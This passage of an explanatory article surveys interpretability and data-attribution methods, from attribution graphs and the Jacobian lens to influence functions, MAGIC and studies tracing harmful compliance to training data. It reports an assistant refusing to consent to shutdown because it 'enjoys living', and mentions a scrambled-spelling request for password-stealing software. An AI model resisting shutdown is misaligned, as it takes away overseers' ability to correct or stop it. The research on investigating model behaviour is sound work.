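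In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate another group, which the researchers labeled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model took two steps, although a shortcut operated alongside them.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers tested this conclusion on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin" but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected the Texas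 features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

The best test was to replace Texas with California inside the model. The researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, since California was nowhere in the prompt. The later part of the computation must be able to take a state and return its capital. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

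Even this evidence has limits. Negative strengths are unnatural because the model's own features are never negative. The researchers also hold the activations before a chosen layer at the altered values, so some features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They acknowledge this and give most weight to what the model writes.

Other graphs revealed things the researchers couldn't have learned by asking the model. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic.

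Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the examples they published are the successes. Incomplete results can also be hard to interpret. The researchers found that Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it starts the line ending in that word, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

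A success rate of one in four is impressive for research into how models work in general, because researchers can choose prompts that suit the method. But a safety team investigating an incident has to explain the model's response to the specific prompt that caused it.

### What the graphs leave out

The most obvious gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Small transformers do this by finding an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it, and Haiku probably does something similar. But the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. It leaves out the search for "Aunt", which happens in the attention patterns that the method freezes.

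This problem is worse when the key step happens in attention. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" to features for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. How strongly one position attends to another depends on multiplying numbers from both positions, so the method attributes attention to pairs of features, one from each position, such as "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". This makes the analysis more complex, because with 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs to consider.

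Error terms are another gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. Unfortunately, attackers have good reason to write prompts unlike anything in the training data.

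A more serious worry is that a transcoder can predict the right activations through steps the model doesn't take. The sparsity penalty may encourage this. Suppose the real model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A cross-layer transcoder is penalized for every active feature, so training might favor a Dallas feature that writes directly to the late layers and skips Texas. The graph would then show a memorized answer even though the model had taken two steps. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders revealed features for Copenhagen and Denmark that repeatedly strengthened each other, but the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph doesn't show this loop.

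Ameisen and colleagues checked how closely the two models agree by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This suggests that the short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than the long ones. Anthropic returned to the problem in July 2025 with *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which studies how transcoders go wrong in a small artificial case.

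*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids transcoders by building its graphs from the model's own neurons. It cites earlier work in which circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. That fits Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to interpret than people thought, although a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily understandable.

ADAG's main purpose is to replace labeling by hand. Hand labels depend on a person's impression of some example texts, which can be wrong even in arithmetic, where there is a correct answer. For example, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was for sums ending in 5. ADAG calculates which earlier words each neuron responds to and which next words it promotes, groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and has a language model describe each group. To score a description, ADAG has a language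 model use it to predict the group's numbers, then calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real numbers.

On questions like the Dallas one, put to the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, ADAG's automatic descriptions of what groups respond to scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. Its descriptions of what groups promote scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human ones. ADAG has an advantage in this comparison because it generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. A person still chooses the number of groups.

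People outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have since reimplemented the method. The models in the library have one to four billion parameters, probably far fewer than Haiku.

### How to tell a good circuit from a bad one

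When researchers disagree about which parts of a model produce a behavior, they need some way to decide who is right. The usual approach is to take a proposed *circuit*, meaning a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, and replace everything outside it with activations from other prompts, averages or zeros. If the behavior survives, the circuit is said to be *faithful*. Mueller and colleagues define this as

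faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is again the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. For example, if the lead is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, which is good for performance but bad as a description of the model.

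The benchmark covers four open-weight models and four types of task, including the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and school science questions. Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. In a separate test of finding particular concepts in the activations, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, a result similar to DeepMind's on harmful prompts.

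Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, turned the benchmark into a competition. One of its scores measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better:

| Method | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.15 | 0.18 |
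| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Averaging the gradient nearly closes the gap on the simple task but worsens the results on the hard one. Some entrants improved on these methods by averaging the scores from several of them, or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another.

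All this assumes that the more faithful circuit is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on pairs of circuits of equal size, checking whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also gave the right kind of answer more often on new prompts (usually the answer the whole model gave). Among circuits found by four standard methods, including attribution patching, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13 to 24% of pairs.

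They explain that replacing the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it handles unusual inputs well. In 100 selected cases where the wrong circuit had scored higher, they restored some of the original signals, and the ranking reversed in 96. The error rate also depends heavily on the replacement values. In an experiment on sentences about ranges of years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 53% when they were zeros. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks instead of one score because the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

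Geng and colleagues also replace the rest of the model when they measure which circuit gives better answers, so they can't be sure that the better circuit is the mechanism the model uses. Their result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a single faithfulness score. It doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's graphs, which explain one prompt at a time and come with their own tests. Those tests also push the model into states it wouldn't normally reach. A swap that produces "Sacramento" is still more convincing than a score, partly because its result is so specific.

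### The Jacobian lens

Building an attribution graph requires a transcoder with millions of features and a lot of labeling. Translating the activations into words takes less work and is enough if one only wants to know which concepts are active partway through an answer.

The oldest method of this kind is the *logit lens*. It applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at a middle layer instead of the last one, which gives a ranking of words. This works fairly well near the end of the model but badly in earlier layers, because they may store the same concept in a different direction.

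Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the last layer's residual stream would change if each number at the middle layer changed slightly. The researchers calculate this table for many positions in a thousand texts, looking at the effects on the same position and all later ones, and take the average, J. To read an activation h, they compute

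word scores = unembedding of (J × h)

after the model's usual rescaling. Imagine a residual stream of only two numbers, in which the unembedding reads the score for "spider" from the second number. At a middle layer the activation is (3, 0), so the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. But suppose that, averaged over many texts, the later layers add half of the first number to the second. Multiplying by J turns (3, 0) into (3, 1.5), and "spider" gets a score of 1.5.

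The averaging is essential. The researchers gave Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". On that prompt, an activation for spiders mainly makes the model say "8", so the gradient from that prompt alone might point to "8". In a thousand unrelated texts, hardly any of which ask about legs, the same activation mostly makes the model more likely to say "spider". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for averaging. If activations followed a bell curve, the average gradient would equal the slope of the straight line that best predicts the output from the activation. Real activations don't quite follow one, so the J-lens only approximates the best linear readout.

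On the spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, with intermediate concepts chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

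The researchers tested whether the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6" by swapping the answers directly. This worked at later layers than swapping the animals did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. In another example, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order.

A word that appears in the J-lens may play no part in how the model does a task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens for both tasks. A model can also use a concept that doesn't appear in the J-lens. When it continues a text with lines of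 fixed width, it has to track the length of each line, but no numbers appear in the J-lens unless someone asks about the length.

The J-lens is also limited to concepts whose names are a single token, and Barez and colleagues note that many concepts take several. They say it is useful in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly show the word the model is about to write.

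The J-lens may not suit every model, either. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. Gurnee and colleagues also found the logit lens quite useful, and claim only that the J-lens is more reliable, especially at earlier layers. The replication doesn't refute their results on Claude, but it is a good reason to run both lenses on a new model before trusting either.

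In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version from its fellowship program, the *J++ lens*. The original version's average gives every position equal weight, even though some positions have very noisy gradients. Suppose a gradient is 1 at 90% of positions and −20 at the other 10%. The average is −1.1, so a few bad positions have turned a positive effect into a negative one. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the learned weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readouts. In the example, giving the bad positions a weight of zero brings the gradient back to 1.

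The J++ lens also borrows a change to the gradient calculation from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses, the model runs exactly as before, but the backward pass treats some quantities that depend on the activations, such as the scaling factors in each layer, as constants. This gives cleaner readouts at early layers. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words.

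In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary. It still consists of one table of numbers per layer, so J-lens users can switch to it without changing anything else.

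## Influence functions: tracing an answer to training documents

An attribution graph takes a model's weights as given. It can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin through the intermediate step of Texas, but not which training texts made it able to do so. *Data attribution* looks for those texts by estimating how a model's behavior would differ if training had left out particular examples, added others, or given some less weight.

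Tracing an answer to training documents can matter for safety. If a chatbot asks its users not to shut it down, researchers would like to know whether it is imitating science fiction. They could test this by retraining the model without the suspected documents, but retraining for each of many millions of documents is impractical. An *influence function* is a formula that estimates the result without retraining.

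### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N examples. Call this average J(θ), and call the loss on a single example L(z, θ). Now give the example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/N removes the example completely, because it cancels that example's share of the average. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

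∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε changes slightly, θ has to move to keep this equation true. Starting from ε = 0, each unit of ε adds ∇L(z, θ) to the left side. Moving θ changes ∇J by H times the movement, where H is the *Hessian*, a table of how fast each gradient changes as each weight changes. The two changes have to cancel, so

change in θ per unit of ε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

To get the effect on some output f, such as the model's loss on a particular answer, multiply by the gradient of f:

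influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Here is the smallest possible example. The "model" is one number, θ, and the training data are 1, 2 and 6. With a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each example, the best θ is the mean, 3. The loss gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The gradient of the average loss is θ − 3, which rises by 1 whenever θ does, so H = 1. The formula therefore gives a change of 3 per unit of ε. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/3, so θ should fall by 1, to 2.0. (If the output of interest were 10θ, its gradient would be 10, and the formula would predict a fall of 10.)

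But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but gives only two-thirds of the actual change, because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Each of the three examples contributes a third of the curvature, so removing one leaves H = 2/3. With that value, θ falls by 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5, which is the exact change.

The error for removing one number shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With a million numbers, the predicted change in the mean is off by one part in a million. But for removing a fifth of the numbers, the predicted change is 20% too small, however large the dataset is.

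The Hessian can also change which documents rank highest. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the output depends equally on both. Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Comparing gradients alone gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first lowers A's score to 0.02 and leaves B's at 1. A's score falls because the rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so A can barely change it.

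### The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Until 2023, the largest network anyone had used them on was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto then scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

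The derivation of influence functions doesn't apply to large networks, because it assumes that training ends at a single best setting of the weights. Large networks usually have many equally good settings. For example, if an output depends only on the product of two weights, 2 and 3 work as well as 1 and 6. The loss is flat between such settings, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly because a model trained for too long fits quirks of its training data.

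So Grosse and colleagues use a modified formula:

change in θ per unit of ε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

G approximates the Hessian but never has negative curvature, and λI adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse always exists. The formula describes the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example slightly better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were, which is different from training from scratch with the example included. The researchers checked their estimates against the effect of this adjustment and left open how well they match real training. They expect the method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit.

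For a model with 52 billion weights, G has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers used iterative methods that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues replaced these methods with *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient at a given token is the activation at the input times the gradient at the output. EK-FAC assumes that the two vary independently, so it can store one table for the inputs and one for the outputs, instead of a single table with an entry for every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table has 10¹² entries, but the two small tables have only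 a million entries each. Since the independence assumption distorts the curvature, EK-FAC uses the small tables only to choose a set of directions. It then measures the curvature along each direction and divides by the result (plus λ). The researchers have to do the slow part only once per model. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

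Scoring the training documents also requires computing a gradient for each one, and doing this for a whole training set is about as much work as a round of training. One shortcut was to score only passages selected with TF-IDF, a keyword measure that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. This can discard a passage that influenced the answer but shares no distinctive words with it. The researchers' other shortcut, query batching, avoids this problem. It computes each document's gradient once and uses it for dozens of queries. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training text.

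### What changed with scale

In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority.

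For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's lonely computer, Hal, learns that the crew is about to leave. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share the theme of the assistant's answer but few of its words. Grosse and colleagues found a similar shift from shared words to shared ideas in programming, mathematics and across languages.

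The researchers conclude that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behavior in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The passages fit that explanation well, but a fine-tuned assistant (one trained further on a smaller dataset) wrote the answer, and the researchers computed the influences on a model that had only been through pretraining. The list therefore omits whatever fine-tuning contributed to the refusal. They also analyzed only the MLPs, leaving out the attention weights.

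Some training passages influence an answer far more than most, but the total influence is spread over so many passages that typical answers probably don't come from memorizing a handful of texts. A passage's influence also falls to nearly zero when its key phrases appear in the reverse of their order in the prompt and answer. For example, if a model is completing "The capital of France is", a text that mentions Paris before France would have very little influence.

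Later tests were less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it did poorly in most of them. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning runs that may not have converged. They also object to how the method defines influence, because a change in a model's weights doesn't always change its behavior.

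### Following the training run

A different approach is to use the training run itself, not just the finished model. Suppose a training step uses document z, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is η. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L(z). The loss on a query q therefore changes by about

−η × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up products like this at several saved checkpoints of the model. It is simple and needs no Hessian, but it assumes that the model keeps everything it learned from z, when later steps usually undo part of it. For example, in a model with a single weight, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change that z made to the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten steps, only about 11% of the change remains. Another method, SGD-influence, includes this factor for every later step. Researchers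 call methods that trace a document's effect through the training run *trajectory-based*.

All these methods compare gradients, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. *TRAK* (2023) shortens them by random projection, which means multiplying every gradient by the same table of random numbers to get, say, 1,024 numbers. Gradients that pointed in similar directions mostly still do so afterward. For a model with 300 million weights, the random table would take up more than a terabyte, so TRAK generates it in blocks without storing all of it.

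*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives a compact version of the resulting score. Leaving out a weighting of the training examples, it is

score of z = φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)

where φ is a projected gradient and Φ is the table of projected gradients for all the training examples. ΦᵀΦ plays the part of the Hessian, and it is now small enough to invert.

According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), when TRAK projects to fewer dimensions, the influence of a truly relevant example shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of dimensions kept. The false influence of unrelated examples shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that share. If TRAK keeps 1,000 dimensions out of a million, real influence may become about 1,000 times smaller while false influence becomes only about 32 times smaller, so an influential document can disappear among irrelevant ones. This result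 is for a simplified statistical model, but it matters in practice because people choose small projections to save storage.

### Differentiating through training

The methods so far approximate the influence function. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates it exactly. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that training is a calculation that always gives the same result, and treats how much each document counts as an input. It then differentiates the final output with respect to those inputs, just as ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights. This derivative is called a *metagradient*.

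MAGIC computes it with REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that goes through the training run backward. At each step, REPLAY retrieves the model's state before the step and the documents used in it. It calculates how much each document affected the final output through that step, and then how the final output depends on the retrieved state, a result it needs for the step before. A document's influence is the sum of its effects over all the steps. The method needs no inverse Hessian and works whether or not training reached a minimum.

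To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its losses with the predicted losses. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 if they are no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods scored 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

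TRAK and EK-FAC are at some disadvantage in this test because they estimate an average over training runs, while MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model. Runs on the same data produce slightly different models if they start from different random weights. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting the result for a single model is harder, and that anyone who can do it perfectly can also get the average by repeating it for several runs. The single-model prediction is also closer to what an investigator wants to know about a model that has already misbehaved.

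Even an exact influence function gives only a straight-line prediction, like the 2.0 in the example with three numbers. MAGIC therefore becomes less accurate as the researchers remove more data, and is noticeably worse at 20% than at 1%.

The main drawback is that each query needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on the image classifier, this is still fast. It takes 15 minutes on one GPU (the type of processor that most AI models run on), while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But 1,000 queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the older methods would need barely more than they do for one query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries. It also notes that a single metagradient can be used to predict the effect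 of removing any subset of the data, so an investigator with one query can test as many groups of suspect documents as they like.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in how much a document counts must not make the metagradient jump. Many standard training procedures fail this condition, and finding a version that meets it can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training, so the method can't give any credit to documents from before that point.

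### Where trajectory-based estimates go wrong

The TracIn formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern language models with the AdamW optimizer. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and divides each step by their typical size. A weight whose gradients are around 0.01 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are around 1. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second, so the formula badly underestimates a document's effect through the first weight.

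Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They left a single example out of one training step, ran the rest of the training again, and compared the real change in loss with the estimates. Then they derived a version of SGD-influence for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. These are the Spearman correlations with the real changes:

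| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helps everywhere, but the learning rate matters just as much. The estimate treats the effect of each step as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. On the image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch came from the last few steps, but it did much worse on examples from early in training. This is a serious limitation for tracing a behavior back to the beginning of pretraining.

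Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate which scores are least reliable. Their measure of the expected error needs no retraining, and it correlated with the real error at between 0.83 and 0.89 on small image classifiers. An investigator could use a similar measure to decide which documents on a list deserve a more intensive check.

### Cost and accuracy side by side

Several software libraries offer these methods. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC, LogIX uses projected gradients, and Bergson includes MAGIC and other methods. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced another library and used it with Bergson to compare methods on one GPU. They trained each model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, removed 50 of the passages one at a time, and measured how the model's loss changed on 64 other passages. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual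 changes, and the time needed for all 64 queries.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 in 21 minutes | Not enough memory |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 in 19 minutes | Not enough memory |
| AdamW-influence, random samples of weights | 0.76 in 28 seconds | 0.63 in 3 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
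| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.37 in 6 minutes |

(TrackStar, like TRAK, uses random projection, with its own correction for curvature. The EK-FAC row is for the new library's version.)

AdamW-influence performs very well here, but the conditions suited it. Training lasted only 16 steps at a low learning rate, conditions under which Deng and colleagues found trajectory-based estimates most reliable. Three of the five people who made the library had also worked on AdamW-influence. The comparison is good evidence about short fine-tuning runs but weak evidence about pretraining, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

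Searching a large training set is still slow. Liu and colleagues report that their library is on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor and can handle a model with 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. In that setup, with EK-FAC, it scores 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about 11 years. More GPUs would shorten this, but most investigators will still have to narrow down the passages first, as Grosse and colleagues did.

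### Do the top documents contain what the model learned?

A correlation with retraining shows that the scores are right on average, but someone reading the ten highest-scoring documents wants to know whether those documents taught the model the behavior in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this directly in *Under the Influence* (2026). They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and removed every sentence with that property that their filters could find. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Then they took the test sentences that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions traced them back to the removed sentences.

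The models had the design of GPT-2 and learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate the property, the researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus its influence on an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"). The best influence methods did as follows:

| Property | Share of the top ten that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" but not "There are all…" | Up to 86% |
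| Word order in questions with "which" | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |

BM25, an ordinary keyword-search formula, got 100% for "himself" and "herself", which isn't surprising because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in that word. It did about as well as the best influence method on questions and worse on everything else. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the worst.

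Many of the other retrieved sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links "boy" with "his", and a model could learn something about "himself" from that. In a parallel study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences of this indirect sort, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. So the model learns grammar from at least some of these sentences.

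The results for facts are harder to defend. With the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think their scaling of the scores favored very short texts. Facts also may not depend on a few particular sentences. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models must have got many of their right answers some other way.

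### Influence and similarity

BM25 finds texts that share words with the answer. It doesn't use the model, so the texts it finds may have had no effect on training. But keyword search and other measures of similarity take so little compute that people often use them as substitutes for influence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, examined how far this is justified. They compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets, with 1,000 documents each. Some methods used gradients and others used the model's activations, word overlap, or embeddings (lists of numbers in which a separate model represents a text's meaning).

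Methods of the same type mostly agreed with each other, but not with methods of other types. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. In another test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. Across types, it passed 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

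They suggest that methods can agree about individual pairs even when their full rankings differ. I don't know of a simple way for this to hold for random pairs, and there is a less favorable explanation.

The test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and that rule can reverse a ranking. If two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others, the average correlation can be near zero even though the predictions are accurate. Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement between methods but did no retraining, so their study can't show which method is right.

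In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) had small models write sentences and retrieved training passages for each sentence. They then trained the model for one more step on those passages and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia, training on the top BM25 passage changed the probability by 159% on average, compared with 4% for the top TrackStar passage and 2% for a random passage. Evidently, a passage that shares words with a factual sentence can have a large effect on the sentence's probability.

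The results for style were different. For a model trained on old books, the top 20 passages from BM25, a keyword search method, changed the probability by 104%, against 43% for random passages and 471% for the researchers' own method, DABGO. Keyword search misses passages that share an author's style but few distinctive words. DABGO trains one copy of the model toward the generated sentence and another away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies.

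One extra training step on a passage shows the effect of seeing it again, which isn't quite the same as the effect of never having seen it. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages ranked by each method. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss more than removing BM25's or TrackStar's. Retraining is the right kind of test, but this one covered only four generated sentences.

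Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence can mislead someone trying to fix a model's behavior by removing the documents that caused it. Suppose 1,000 web pages contain the same false claim. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other 999 remain, so each page's influence is close to zero. An influence function adds up these individual effects, so it also predicts almost no change from removing all 1,000, even though the model might never have learned the claim without them. Keyword search would find the pages easily, and retraining without the whole group would show whether they were responsible.

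## Goodfire and Ai2: finding the training examples behind an unwanted behavior

Researchers can get around this problem by looking for groups of training examples instead of single ones. In 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire searched about 260,000 examples this way and found some that made models more willing to help with harmful requests. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues reported the results that June in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), and Ai2 published its own account in September.

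### What a model learns from pairs of answers

The examples came from *preference training*, a common part of post-training. Each one consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Ai2 uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × margin))

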